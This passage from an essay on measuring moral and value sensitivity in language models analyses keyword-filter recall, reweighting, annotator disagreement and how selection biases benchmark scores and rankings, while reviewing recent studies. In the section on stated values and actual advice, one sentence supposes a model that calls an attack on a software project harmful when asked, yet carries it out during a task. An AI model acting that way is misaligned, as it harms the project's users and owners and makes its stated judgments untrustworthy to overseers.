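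| Relevant share of rejected texts | Texts to read for about 25 finds |
|---|---|
| 10% | 250 |
| 2.5% | 1,000 |
| 0.5% | 5,000 |
| 0.1% | 25,000 |

Researchers who study hate speech have an even harder time finding examples. According to *NaijaHate* (2024), a study of Nigerian tweets, hate speech typically makes up between 0.003% and 0.7% of posts on large platforms. Finding 25 examples would take about 3,600 texts at the top of that range and more than 800,000 at the bottom. This helps explain why these researchers search by keyword so often. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech datasets, counted 73 that used keywords or hashtags, compared with 26 that chose particular pages and 25 that chose particular users.

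Small samples also tend to make filters look better than they are. Webber gives an example in which true recall is 25% and annotators read 100 kept and 100 rejected texts. Over many repetitions, the recall estimates average 31%, because the few samples with almost no relevant rejected texts produce very high estimates. He warns that people who evaluate their own system and report a single figure have an incentive to keep the sample small, since a small sample is less likely to reveal something they missed. Reporting an interval removes much of this incentive, because a smaller sample widens the interval.

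An auditor can save some reading by splitting the rejected texts into groups. A language model could score them all for likely moral content, and people could then read a larger share of the high scorers. If group $s$ has $N_s$ texts, and annotators find $r_s$ relevant texts in a sample of $n_s$, the estimated number of missed texts is

$$\hat{R}_0 = \sum_s N_s \times \frac{r_s}{n_s}$$

The low-scoring group still needs its own sample. If 6,000 of the 96,000 rejected texts score high and a quarter of them are relevant, that group contains 1,500 misses. If just 1% of the other 90,000 are relevant, they add another 900. An auditor who skipped the low-scoring group would estimate recall at 62% instead of 50%. Blair and Maron could give only an upper limit on recall for this reason.

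### Recovering population figures from an enriched sample

The same calculation can correct a dataset whose builder deliberately oversampled high-scoring texts. Suppose the builder scores 100,000 texts for similarity to moral seed words, then draws 1,000 from the top 5% and 1,000 from the rest. Annotators find that 60% of the first group and 15% of the second are moral.

| | Top 5% | Remaining 95% | Total |
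|---|---|---|---|
| Texts in the source | 5,000 | 95,000 | 100,000 |
| Texts in the sample | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Moral texts in the sample | 600 | 150 | 750 |
| Source texts per sampled text | 5 | 95 | |
| Estimated moral texts in the source | 3,000 | 14,250 | 17,250 |

Moral texts make up 37.5% of the sample but only 17.25% of the source, because each sampled text from the remaining 95% represents 19 times as many source texts as one from the top 5%.

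The correction matters even more for recall. The top 5% supplied 600 of the 750 moral texts in the sample, so a researcher who forgot the weights would conclude that this cutoff catches 80% of moral texts. In the source, it catches 3,000 of the 17,250 moral texts, or about 17%.

The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus resembles this example, but Trager and colleagues used a separate cutoff for each moral concern. A comment could be in the top 5% for care and far below it for purity. With five cutoffs, for instance, between 5% and 25% of the pool could pass at least one, so the weight of 19 doesn't apply to moral content as a whole. The researchers also drew many comments more than once, and removing duplicates reduced the sample from about 20,000 comments to 16,123. Reweighting the corpus properly would require each comment's scores and the number of comments in the pool that passed each combination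 of cutoffs.

Builders can avoid the need for weights by labelling a plain random sample as well. Koch, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) did this in *GENDIS*, a study of how people refer to gender in comments on popular YouTube channels in India, Kenya and Nigeria. For each country, three annotators labelled 1,500 comments found with a keyword list, 1,500 drawn at random from all comments, and 200 that matched no keyword. They labelled 66% of the keyword comments as related to gender, compared with 23.8% of the random sample in Kenya, 30.3% in India and 35.0% in Nigeria.

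The keywords also changed the kind of comments found. Koch and colleagues sorted the gender-related comments into negative, neutral and positive. Among the random comments on which the annotators agreed, 18% were negative. In the rest of the dataset, most of which came from the keyword search, the share was about 58%, based on the published counts. The keyword lists included many slurs and other terms from research on sexism, so a high share of hostile comments is unsurprising. But someone who saw only the keyword comments might conclude that most talk about gender on these channels is hostile.

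A builder can also estimate recall more simply by labeling a random sample of the whole source and calculating the share of relevant texts in the sample that contain a listed word. This is less efficient than sampling only the rejected texts. In the example with 100,000 texts, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about 48 relevant texts, 24 of them with a match, and the interval for recall would run from about 35% to 65% instead of 40% to 61%. However, the builder also learns the base rate and can test any other word list on the same labels.

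### When annotators disagree

All of these calculations treat "morally relevant" as a fact about a text, but annotators often disagree about it. Skorski and Landowska (2025), in *Beyond Human Judgment*, measured agreement on whether a text had any moral content. Kappa, adjusted for rare labels, was 0.34 for the Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus and 0.38 for the Reddit corpus, which means two annotators gave the same answer for about 67% and 69% of texts. Coin flips would give 50%.

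Skorski and Landowska then estimated the correct labels with a statistical model that gives more weight to reliable annotators. By this standard, the average annotator missed 52.7% of the texts that expressed a given moral foundation and wrongly marked 10.1% of those that didn't. Three language models from the time missed 19.4% and wrongly marked 16.1%. These error rates are approximate because the correct labels were estimated from the annotators' answers.

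Annotation errors in a reject pile can make a filter's recall look much lower than it is. Suppose a filter rejected 96,000 texts, none of them relevant. A single annotator who wrongly marks 10.1% of texts as relevant would report about 101 misses in a sample of 1,000. Scaled up to the whole pile, that is roughly 9,700 missed texts, and the filter would seem to have a recall of 20% instead of 100%.

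Using three annotators helps only partly. If they made their errors independently, at the average rates above, the usual rules for combining their answers would work like this:

| Count a text as relevant if marked by | Relevant texts found | Irrelevant texts wrongly counted |
|---|---|---|
| At least one annotator | 85% | 27% |
| At least two | 46% | 3% |
| All three | 11% | 0.1% |

Real annotators tend to make mistakes on the same texts, so they gain less from working in threes than the table suggests. A better procedure is to have the annotators review every rejected text that any of them marked, explain their reasons and decide whether to keep their labels. They should also recheck a random sample of the texts that nobody marked. Becker and colleagues found many missed moralisations with a similar recheck.

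Some annotator errors resemble the filter's own. The guidelines for *The Moral Foundations Weibo Corpus* (2024), a collection of Chinese social media posts, warn that very literal readings miss nuances, while relying too much on intuition makes annotators inconsistent. A very literal annotator, who sees a moral issue only when a text names one, will miss many of the same texts as the word list, so the audit will find too few of the filter's misses and overstate its recall. Annotators who see moral issues in trivial matters, such as a late reply to a message, will cause the audit to understate recall.

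Training annotators can hide disagreement as well as reduce it. For the Reddit corpus, Trager and colleagues trained 27 students for two months and kept five as the main annotators, partly because their labels were the most reliable. They also told the annotators not to suppress their own beliefs to reach agreement. This was sensible, because a group that learns to agree on the obvious cases may leave out the doubtful ones that an audit needs to find.

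Since no single definition will satisfy everyone, a builder can report recall under two. The narrow definition counts a text as relevant if at least two of the three annotators stand by the label after the second look, while the broad one requires only one annotator. Suppose that in the 100,000-text example the narrow definition gives the figures used before, 2,400 relevant texts among those kept and 25 in the sample of 1,000 rejected ones, and the broad definition raises them to 3,000 and 80. Under the broad definition, the filter missed an estimated 7,680 texts, and recall is 3,000 out of 10,680, or 28%, with an interval from about 24% to 33%.

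Broad recall will often be lower, because annotators are more likely to disagree about a moral issue that the text doesn't name. It could be higher, for instance if annotators disagree mainly about texts that use moral words in trivial ways. The Reddit corpus allows a different pair of definitions, a narrow one limited to the moral foundations and a broad one that adds thin moral judgments. Koch and colleagues released each annotator's labels separately. If a builder does the same, readers can recalculate recall under whichever definition they prefer.

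## How selection changes scores, rankings and value profiles

A filter with a recall of 28% can still produce a fair benchmark. If a model does equally well on matched cases, which contain a listed word, and unmatched ones, which don't, its score on the kept cases is a fair estimate of its score on all of them, and the only loss is a smaller sample. Suppose a source holds 4,800 relevant texts and the filter keeps 2,400. For a model that answers 80% correctly, the 95% margin of error grows from about 1.1 percentage points to 1.6, which hardly matters.

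Low recall distorts the score when the model does better or worse on the kept cases than on the others. Call the full set of relevant cases the target. For each case in it, let $Y$ be 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if not, and let $S$ be 1 if the filter keeps the case and 0 if it doesn't. The benchmark score is the mean of $Y$ over the kept cases, or $E[SY]/E[S]$, and subtracting the target score $E[Y]$ gives

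$$\text{benchmark mean} - \text{target mean} = \frac{E[SY] - E[S]\,E[Y]}{E[S]} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(S, Y)}{E[S]}$$

The covariance in the numerator is positive if the filter tends to keep cases the model gets right, negative if it tends to keep cases the model gets wrong, and zero if selection is unrelated to whether the model is right. The denominator is the share of relevant cases the filter selects, which is its recall. Survey statisticians use the same formula for the error caused by differences between people who answer a questionnaire and those who don't.

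For a filter that simply keeps or drops each case, with recall $r$, the formula reduces to

$$\text{benchmark mean} - \text{target mean} = (1 - r)\,(\text{matched score} - \text{unmatched score})$$

If the filter has a recall of 50% and the model scores 10 points higher on matched cases than on unmatched ones, the benchmark overstates the model's score by 5 points. This error doesn't depend on the number of items, so collecting ten times as many cases with the same filter narrows the margin of error but doesn't reduce the overstatement.

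Filtering could also make a model look worse than it is. Accidental matches, like the ValueNet scenario filed under power because it contains the phrase "under the influence", may be harder to answer than ordinary cases, so a filter that returns many of them could lower the model's score.

### A ranking that reverses

Users often care more about which of two models is better than about the exact scores. Here are two invented models:

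| | Matched cases | Unmatched cases | Target, if 20% of cases are matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 60% | 67.0% |
| Model B | 88% | 80% | 81.6% |

Model A leads by 7 points on a benchmark that contains only matched cases, but Model B leads by 14.6 points on the target. Model A is very good at cases where the writer has named the value and poor at the rest, and the filter has removed nearly all the evidence of that weakness.

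If $m$ is the share of matched cases in the target, the models tie when

$$95m + 60(1 - m) = 88m + 80(1 - m)$$

This gives $m = 20/27$, or about 74%. A leads above that value and B leads below it. If B's score also fell by 35 points on unmatched cases, to 53%, A would lead at any value of $m$. Both benchmark scores would be too high, but the ranking would be right. So the ranking can be wrong only when the models differ in how much their scores fall on unmatched cases.

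A recall audit can show whether a benchmark's recall is above or below 74%. The filter in the earlier worked example had an estimated recall of 50%, with an interval from 40% to 61%. The whole interval is below 74%, so B would lead on the target if the scores on unmatched cases were right. But the audit found only 25 unmatched cases. If A got 15 of them right and B got 20, their 95% intervals would overlap, at about 41% to 77% for A and 61% to 91% for B. Even 100 unmatched cases would leave a margin of error of about 12 points on a 20-point difference, so a builder needs a few hundred to check a ranking this way.

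A builder who tests only matched cases can conclude very little about target scores. At a recall of 50%, if A scores 95% on matched cases, its target score could be anywhere from 47.5% (if it fails every unmatched case) to 97.5% (if it passes them all). The filter would need a recall of about 93.5% to guarantee A's lead without assumptions about the unmatched cases.

### How many items each value gets

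Most value benchmarks cover several values, and a word list affects how many items each value gets. The number depends on how many keywords the value has and how often people use them. ValueNet's ten keyword lists are similar in length, from 15 to 21 words, so word frequency probably matters more. The benevolence list includes "love" and "parents", which must appear very often in posts about relationships, while the stimulation list has rarer words such as "daring" and "innovative". Benevolence is the largest group in Qiu and colleagues' chart of group sizes, though they don't give exact counts.

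Plain counts distort a value profile, a summary of how strongly a model expresses each value, when some values have more items than others. Suppose a benchmark has 600 benevolence items and 200 power items, and a model sides with the value in half of each. A plain count gives 300 choices for benevolence and 100 for power, so the model appears to express benevolence three times as strongly as power. Dividing each count by the number of items for that value gives 50% for both.

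*Do Differences in Values Influence Disagreements in Online Discussions?* faced a related problem because the dictionary it used for the Schwartz values has more words for some values than for others. In one method of building value profiles for Reddit users, it counted the comments that contained any of a value's words, then gave more weight to values with fewer words. This corrects for the length of a list but not for the frequency of its words. If ten common words for benevolence match 600 comments and twenty rare words for power match 200, the raw ratio is 3 to 1. Dividing each count by the length of its list gives 60 and 10, which raises the ratio to 6 to 1.

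An average over all items has the same weakness as a raw profile. The table shows BERT's accuracy after Qiu and colleagues trained it on ValueNet. The balanced version of the dataset drops some benevolence items labelled "no" or "unrelated", and the augmented version adds low-agreement items, labelled "unrelated". The last row is the plain average of the ten accuracies above it.

| Value | Original | Balanced | Augmented |
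|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Benevolence | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Hedonism | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Tradition | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Stimulation | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Achievement | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| Security | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Universalism | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Self-direction | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Power | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| Every item counts equally | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
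| Every value counts equally | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.54 |

On the original version, BERT scores 61% when every item counts equally and 57% when every value counts equally. The selection formula explains the difference if $S$ is the number of items for a value and $Y$ is BERT's accuracy on that value. The covariance between $S$ and $Y$ is positive because BERT was generally more accurate on values with more items. In the balanced version, which has fewer benevolence items, the difference shrinks to about 2 points.

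A difference of four points can be as large as the gap between competing methods. On the augmented version, *EAVIT* reports a single accuracy for each method. Its own system scored 0.80 on the validation set, while GPT-4o-mini, asked about one value at a time, scored 0.75. Both scored 0.78 on the test set. These figures don't show whether either system was strong mainly on the largest groups.

### What equal weighting repairs

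The simplest remedy is to compute a score for each value and average those scores. *From Values to Opinions* (2023) instead weighted the values equally in the test itself, drawing 50 ValueNet scenarios for each value, 25 labelled "yes" and 25 "no". It asked language models whether they would behave the same way, to test how well they could predict the behaviour of people with a given set of values. A specially trained Llama model had an average error of 0.071, compared with 0.073 for one without that training but with a detailed prompt.

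The ranking of those two models depends on how much weight each value gets. The untrained model did slightly better on benevolence, with an error of 0.118 against 0.125, and the trained one did better on the average of the other nine values. If benevolence carried more than about 36% of the weight, and the other nine shared the rest equally, the untrained model would rank higher. The size of one keyword group can therefore decide a close comparison, though a lead this small means little, since the trained model's improvement was statistically significant only for achievement and self-direction.

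Drawing equal numbers of "yes" and "no" items also fixes a problem that equal weighting does not. On the original ValueNet, BERT correctly identified 74% of the "no" items but only 39% of the "yes" items. Suppose it had these same accuracies on two values. If four-fifths of the items for the first value were "no", BERT would score 67% on it. If four-fifths of the items for the second were "yes", it would score 46%. A reader would conclude that BERT handles the first value much better, when the only difference is whether the items that matched the keywords were mostly violations or mostly good deeds.

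The label mix may also explain part of the drop in benevolence accuracy, from 0.68 to 0.58, in the balanced version. Qiu and colleagues attribute the drop to the smaller number of benevolence items. But they removed "no" and "unrelated" items, which BERT classified more accurately than "yes" items, so the remaining set would have been harder even for an equally capable model.

Reweighting the values cannot restore cases that the keyword search missed. If every benevolence item contains a word like "love" or "loyal", giving benevolence a tenth of the total weight still leaves out cases without such words, such as a friend repeating a secret. The selection formula applies within each value as well as across the whole benchmark, and the gap between matched and unmatched cases may differ between values. For example, the power list includes "dominance" and "force", which sound more negative than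 most words used to describe a promotion. A model tested on the resulting items might appear more opposed to power than it would on a wider range of cases.

Equal weighting also makes the total less certain when some groups are small. If a benchmark has 2,000 items for one value and 50 for another, and a model gets 70% right on both, the margin of error is about 2 points when every item has equal weight. It rises to over 6 points when the two values have equal weight, because the 50 items then make up half the score.

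Equal weights are not always right either, because some values really are more common than others. *Beyond Independent Labels* (2026) reports frequencies from 0.24% for humility to 8.6% for societal security in English news and manifesto sentences labelled for 19 Schwartz values. At those rates, its test set of 14,569 sentences holds about 35 for humility and 1,250 for societal security. *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?* (2026) uses data from the same family, and its main measure is macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of the values with equal weight. Macro-F1 suits someone who wants to know whether a system can handle rare values, but estimating how often the system will make mistakes on news articles requires the natural frequencies. ValueNet's group sizes suit neither purpose, because they reflect how common the keywords are and how many of the retrieved scenarios were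 kept after labelling.

### Items the annotators disagreed on

Many datasets undergo a second selection that removes items with low agreement, as ValueNet's three-out-of-four rule did. Qiu and colleagues explain in their ethical statement that they looked for commonly agreed attitudes to everyday scenarios because Schwartz's values are recognised across cultures. But people can agree that loyalty matters and still disagree about whether reporting a friend to the police is disloyal. They acknowledge that attitudes to some scenarios may vary dramatically between cultures, and they limit the dataset to English-speaking cultures in North America.

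The rule also removes fewer contested cases than it appears to. Suppose half of all workers would answer "yes" to a scenario and half "no". Four workers chosen at random will split two against two only 37.5% of the time. In the other 62.5%, at least three will agree by chance, and the scenario will enter the dataset with a label that another four workers might well reverse. A scenario on which 90% of workers would agree gets through about 95% of the time. The rule therefore reduces the share of contested cases but makes the remaining ones look settled. A model that gives a defensible answer to one of them has an even chance of being marked wrong.

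Annotators agree more about some values than others, so the rule is likely to remove more items for some values than for others. Borenstein, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Human Values in Online Communities*, asked three annotators to rank Reddit posts by how closely they related to a value. Agreement was higher for security and universalism than for self-direction. The paper's value classifier, trained partly on ValueNet, also ranked posts more accurately for security than for self-direction. If this pattern is general, builders who drop low-agreement items will tend to keep the items models do well on. The covariance in the formula will then be positive and the scores too high. The evidence is thin, because each annotator ranked only five sets of three posts per value.

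Skorski and Landowska measured agreement separately for each moral foundation. On the Twitter corpus, two annotators gave the same answer about 86% of the time for care and 76% for authority, so a strict agreement rule would discard a larger share of the authority labels. On the Reddit corpus, it would discard a larger share of labels for fairness (82% agreement) than for sanctity (just under 92%). Agreement on sanctity may be high partly because sanctity is rare, since annotators can easily agree that something is absent when it nearly always is.

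Skorski and Landowska also criticise an earlier comparison, which found that language models outperformed people at recognising moral values. It set the correct answers by strict majority vote, which they say excluded nuanced moral content. Their own method uses all the annotators' answers and still favours the models over the average annotator on most moral foundations, so the dropped items don't seem to have reversed the overall conclusion in this case.

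Agreement among annotators doesn't guarantee a correct label either. In one quoted Reddit comment, the writer calls a therapist's breach of confidence "immoral and extremely disrespectful", yet none of the annotators detected any moral language in it. A rule that keeps unanimous items would have kept this comment with the wrong label.

### Evidence on explicit and implicit cases

No published study of a value benchmark seems to compare the same models on moral situations with and without a listed word, so we don't know how large the gap is for current models or how often it would change a ranking. The strongest models of late 2026 may have no gap on simple stories, in which case a word filter would do little harm to those scores.

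The Moralization Corpus comes closest to such a comparison. About half of the moral passages that language models missed in it contained an implicit demand they had overlooked. This suggests that models miss unstated moral points more often than stated ones, but the figure covers only errors. If implicit demands were just as common among the passages the models got right, there would be no difference between the two.

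Skorski and Landowska found that a ranking of models can change with the source of the texts. Their measure is balanced accuracy, which averages a model's accuracy on texts that express a foundation and on texts that don't. These are the results for loyalty:

| Model | Reddit | Twitter | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 81% | 72% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 84% | 80% | 85% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 83% | 80% | 83% |

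Claude came first on Reddit and Twitter and last on news, where it missed 45% of the texts that expressed loyalty, compared with 9% on Reddit. The three collections differ in topic and length, and crowd workers labelled the news while trained annotators labelled the other two. Word lists or similarity scores also helped select the texts in all three. A loyalty score from one collection may therefore not hold for another, but the table can't show that explicit wording was the reason.

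An older comparison hints at how a keyword search affects a test. *Do Differences in Values Influence Disagreements in Online Discussions?* tried several methods on ValueNet and on ValueArg, a set of arguments that people had submitted. On ValueArg, the dictionary method scored an F1 of 0.64, while a trivial method that reports every value in every text scored 0.11. On ValueNet, the scores were 0.45 and 0.40, so looking for value words helped very little there.

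One likely explanation is that ValueNet's own keyword search had already removed the texts without value words. Its "unrelated" scenarios also contain keywords, so checking for value words does little to separate them from the related ones. But the dictionary and ValueNet's keyword lists aren't identical, and the two datasets differ in other ways.

In the same comparison, a model trained on ValueNet outscored the dictionary on ValueNet (0.59 to 0.45) but scored below it on the arguments (0.52 to 0.64). Much of this reversal is probably due to the model's advantage on data similar to its training data.

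### Lessons from hate speech

Researchers on abusive language have studied biased sampling for longer. *Confronting Abusive Language Online* (2020) summarises a 2019 study by Wiegand and colleagues that compared datasets collected in different ways. The platform and sampling method affected whether a dataset contained mostly explicit abuse or mostly implicit abuse, such as stereotypes. Classifiers trained on datasets with explicit abuse and less biased sampling did well on other datasets of the same kind. Datasets with implicit abuse and biased sampling had peculiarities that usually didn't carry over to other data.

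One well-known dataset contains many tweets about women in sports, which *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse* (2020) attributes to how its builders sampled tweets. A classifier trained on it could learn to treat talk of women's football as a sign of sexism. It would then fail on sexist remarks about other subjects, such as a woman's driving, but still score well on the dataset's own test tweets, because they came from the same search as the training tweets.

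*Hidden behind the obvious* (2022) argues that keywords would mislead classifiers even in a perfectly sampled dataset, because offensive language is always more likely than abuse to contain slurs and swear words. It still recommends against starting with a keyword search. A less biased method, boosted random sampling, draws a random sample first and then applies the selection criteria. The paper also treats an accurate picture of real abuse in the evaluation data as more important than wide coverage of every kind of abuse in the training data. A value benchmark is evaluation data, so this advice applies to it directly.

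The hate speech results apply only partly to value benchmarks. Most of them concern classifiers trained on a skewed dataset, whereas a general language model is usually only tested on a value benchmark, so it wouldn't learn from the benchmark to treat the sports topic as a clue. But the sampling method would still determine the mix of explicit and implicit cases, and that mix would affect the score if the model handles one kind better than the other.

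Researchers could measure the gap for values with existing data. *Do Schwartz Higher-Order Values Help Sentence-Level Human Value Detection?* (2026) describes the evidence for values in labelled news and manifesto sentences as often implicit and spread across many different words. Researchers could split the sentences that express a value by whether they contain a word from a Schwartz dictionary, then report each model's recall on both groups. That would measure how well models recognise values in news and manifestos, but a benchmark of everyday dilemmas would need a similar test on its own source.

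## Moral words as cues in the question and as scores for the answer

If a scenario includes the sentence "Dana betrayed Tom," the word "betrayed" already identifies the moral issue, so the scenario can test a model's moral judgment but very little of its moral sensitivity.

The tester's question can give the same hint. "Did Dana do anything wrong?" prompts the model to look for wrongdoing in any story, however plain the wording. A test of sensitivity needs a task that doesn't mention morality. For example, Dana could ask for help with a cheerful lunch invitation to Tom, two days after telling his colleagues about his job search. A model that detected the broken confidence might suggest that she talk to him about it first. Taking the moral words out of a scenario therefore removes only one of two cues, and several experiments on this subject left the one in the question.

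### Tests that point out what matters

*Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the moral competence of language models. Almost all of them used what the survey calls moral packaging, in which whoever prepared the scenarios had already highlighted the morally relevant features. By the survey's count, only one paper gave models a raw stream of information and left them to find the moral details. All but one of the papers asked for verdicts, but only 23 tested whether models could weigh the relevant features of a case. Some of those did so indirectly, by varying a scenario and checking whether the answer changed.

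Packaging is a wider problem than word lists. The story of Marco and the tip jar contains no obvious moral vocabulary, but it is still packaged, because nearly every detail bears on the theft. A word filter also needs existing texts to search, and only 14 of the 69 papers used cases from real-world sources, while 37 used artificial dilemmas such as trolley problems. The survey therefore doesn't show how many benchmarks give models verbal cues, but it does show that tidy vignettes are an easier test than most real situations, even without the moral words.

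### Taking the moral language out

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning What Matters*, ran two experiments with six language models. In the first, the models did five tasks for each of 12 vignettes from published datasets: list the morally relevant features, weight them, give reasons, reach a judgment and identify what further information would help. Twenty-two people recruited online did the same tasks, and the researchers picked the best human answer for each vignette. Another 590 people then compared the answers in pairs and chose the better one on each task.

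The second experiment used 12 new vignettes. The researchers took 30 stories from an unpublished pool of 351 and had GPT-4o remove morally loaded language that might cue particular responses. A moral philosopher then chose the best 12. These stories also hid the relevant features among irrelevant details. Another 586 people judged the answers.

The published results are log-odds, which convert into the chance that a judge prefers a model's answer to the lay person's. These are the chances for the first task, identifying the morally relevant features:

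| Model | Published vignettes | New vignettes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | no significant difference |
| o1 | 56% | no significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Llama 3.3 | no significant difference | no significant difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | no significant difference | 45% |

Four models did better than lay people on the published vignettes. None did better on the new vignettes, and three did worse. In the second experiment, no model differed significantly from lay people in giving reasons or reaching a conclusion. These results are consistent with moral wording helping models find the issue more than it helps them reason about it.

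The experiments don't establish that the wording was responsible, because the two sets of vignettes differed in other ways. The models may have seen the published vignettes during training, and only the new ones were designed to hide relevant features among irrelevant details. The human answers used as the standard also changed between experiments. Professional philosophers did no better than lay people in the second experiment, so the judges may have rewarded something other than moral skill, such as a plain style. All six models date from 2024 or early 2025.

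### MORPH-1K

Four of the same researchers later reached a more optimistic conclusion. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026) argue that a morally sensitive model should pick out the same features of a case whether or not the case comes with irrelevant material. Their benchmark, MORPH-1K, has 1,000 short cases. The irrelevant material is an unrelated emotional or neutral story, extra details within the case, or an earlier chat about something else.

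Eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, listed the morally relevant features of each case with and without noise. The researchers turned the features into vectors with an embedding model, matched each feature in one list with the most similar feature in the other, and averaged the similarities. As a baseline, they compared each model's answers for the two cases in each of 500 unrelated pairs, which scored between 0.57 and 0.69, depending on the model. Clean and noisy versions of the same case scored between 0.80 and 0.86 on average, well above the baseline for every model and every kind of noise.

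The noise changed how many features most models listed, which the researchers interpret as a change of format more than of content. They also tested a very small model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, which scored at or below the floor in several conditions, so the measure can detect a model that loses track of the case.

The average score may not detect a model that misses one important feature. Suppose a model lists five features for the clean case and finds only four of them in the noisy one. If the four matches score 0.90 each and the nearest match for the missing feature scores 0.60, the average is (4 × 0.90 + 0.60)/5 = 0.84. That is within the range the researchers count as stable, even if the missing feature was the most important. A score above the floor shows that two answers concern the same case, but not that both identify everything morally relevant in it.

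A word list also shaped the cases at nearly every step. The researchers gave the eMFD to Claude Opus 4.6 and asked it for themes that exemplified each moral foundation. GPT-5.4 then wrote 4,532 vignettes on those themes. The researchers kept a vignette only if its ratio of moral to non-moral words on the eMFD was at least 1 and it scored above average on the intended foundation, which ruled out 318. Among the rest, they prioritised those with the highest eMFD scores to favour "the clearest exemplars".

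The procedure pushes the benchmark towards cases whose wording signals the foundation, although a high eMFD score doesn't guarantee obvious moral language. GPT-5.4 then added irrelevant details as noise, which diluted that wording without removing it. The researchers accepted a new version only if its ratio of moral to non-moral words had fallen and its moral content was unchanged. A model that relied heavily on moral vocabulary could still pass the test with this noise, because the vocabulary would remain.

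The two studies are therefore compatible. MORPH-1K gives fairly good evidence that strong models from 2026 aren't easily distracted from a clearly worded moral issue. *Discerning What Matters* gives weaker evidence that some older models overlooked issues in plain wording. Neither tests the newer models on plain wording alone. Both explicitly prompted models for morally relevant features, so neither measures whether a model would raise the issue unprompted.

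### Irrelevant stories and changed verdicts

MORPH-1K took its emotional stories from *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026), which found much less stability. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues collected 30 short texts and 30 images, a third pleasant, a third neutral and a third unpleasant. A text might describe a picnic or a foul smell. They showed models these texts and images before questions from three existing moral benchmarks and measured how much the probability of each answer changed.

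On dilemmas without a clear answer, the texts moved the probability of choosing an action by 10 to 21 percentage points on average. On questions with a clearly better option, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run, unpleasant texts reduced the probability that Llama 3.2 3B would choose it by 30 points. Much of that drop was not caused by the unpleasantness, since the largest drop relative to a neutral text was 9 points. The emotional content clearly mattered in another test, where an unpleasant text made Gemma 3 4B 48 points more likely to call other people's everyday behaviour wrong than it was with no text, and 53 points more likely than with a neutral one.

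Most of the models in these experiments were small, with 3 to 4 billion parameters, and GPT-4.1's answers consistently changed less. That may be why the larger models tested on MORPH-1K looked so stable with the same 30 texts. The two studies also measured different things. A model can list the same moral features twice but weigh them differently, which changes its verdict while its MORPH-1K score stays high.

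The neutral texts give the most useful result for anyone testing the effect of moral words. If adding an irrelevant paragraph can shift a verdict by 20 points, a tester who sees a shift after rewriting a scenario can't assume that the moral words caused it.

### Stated values and actual advice

A model may also identify a value as relevant when asked and then give an answer that doesn't reflect it. Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, built a set of 4,941 situations in which somebody wants advice, and rewrote them to remove explicit mentions of values. They asked each model which of the ten Schwartz values its advice should encourage or discourage. The model then advised the person, once directly and once after four steps of reasoning. A second language model identified the values in the advice.

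The score is macro-F1, which would be 1 if the advice always matched the stated values. Random labels would score about 0.30.

| Model | Immediate advice | Advice after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.44 | 0.40 |

Reasoning made the match slightly worse for three of the four models. The low overall scores probably exaggerate the gap between values and conduct. The scoring treats a value that never comes up in the advice as neutral, so a model that endorses tradition in general loses points when it helps someone choose a laptop without mentioning tradition. The model that labelled the advice also agreed only moderately with human labels (kappa of about 0.62).

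The study can't show what effect removing the value words had, because it has no version of the situations with the words left in. The prompts for advice also included definitions of the ten values, so the model still saw much of the removed vocabulary.

Such a gap could do more harm when a model acts on its own rather than giving advice. A model might label an attack on a software project harmful when asked about it separately, yet still carry one out during a task. A lexicon wouldn't be the cause of this gap between judgment and conduct, and even a perfect score on recognising moral issues wouldn't rule it out.

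### Counting moral words in the answer

Researchers also use moral lexicons to score what models write. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) asked six models about a person who witnesses an assault, a burglary or a fraud. The culprit ranged from a stranger to a close relative, and the crime from minor to critical. For each case, the models were asked whether it is right to report the crime, whether people do report it, and whether the model itself would. Each model also gave a reason, and the researchers counted the MFD 2.0 words in it.

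The models leaned towards fairness when explaining what is right, but used more loyalty words when predicting what people would do, especially when the culprit was a friend or relative. The models' own decisions resembled their judgments of what is right.

The average reason contained fewer than six listed words, with a little over two for care, about 1.3 each for authority and fairness, and just under one for loyalty. With counts this low, one word can change a profile a lot. In one example, o3-mini explained that people often don't report a best friend's burglary. The reason scored 0.67 for loyalty and 0.33 for authority, based on the three words "loyalty", "betraying" and "illegal".

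Sanctity words appeared in about one in a hundred reasons, so the researchers dropped the category and rescaled the other four. This makes almost no difference to the other scores, but it leaves the study with no measure of sanctity. The crimes were punching someone, breaking into a shop and padding an expense claim, none of which calls for any mention of purity. A reader who saw only the remaining categories might wrongly conclude that the models put no weight on sanctity.

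Some of the listed words describe the case more than the model's values. "Punching" counts as care, and one of the assault prompts already contains it. "Fraud" counts as fairness and "police" as authority, so a response can score on both just by stating what happened and whom to tell. "Family" and "company" both count as loyalty, so a response gains a loyalty point by calling a culprit's brother "family" or by mentioning the company in a case about padded expenses.

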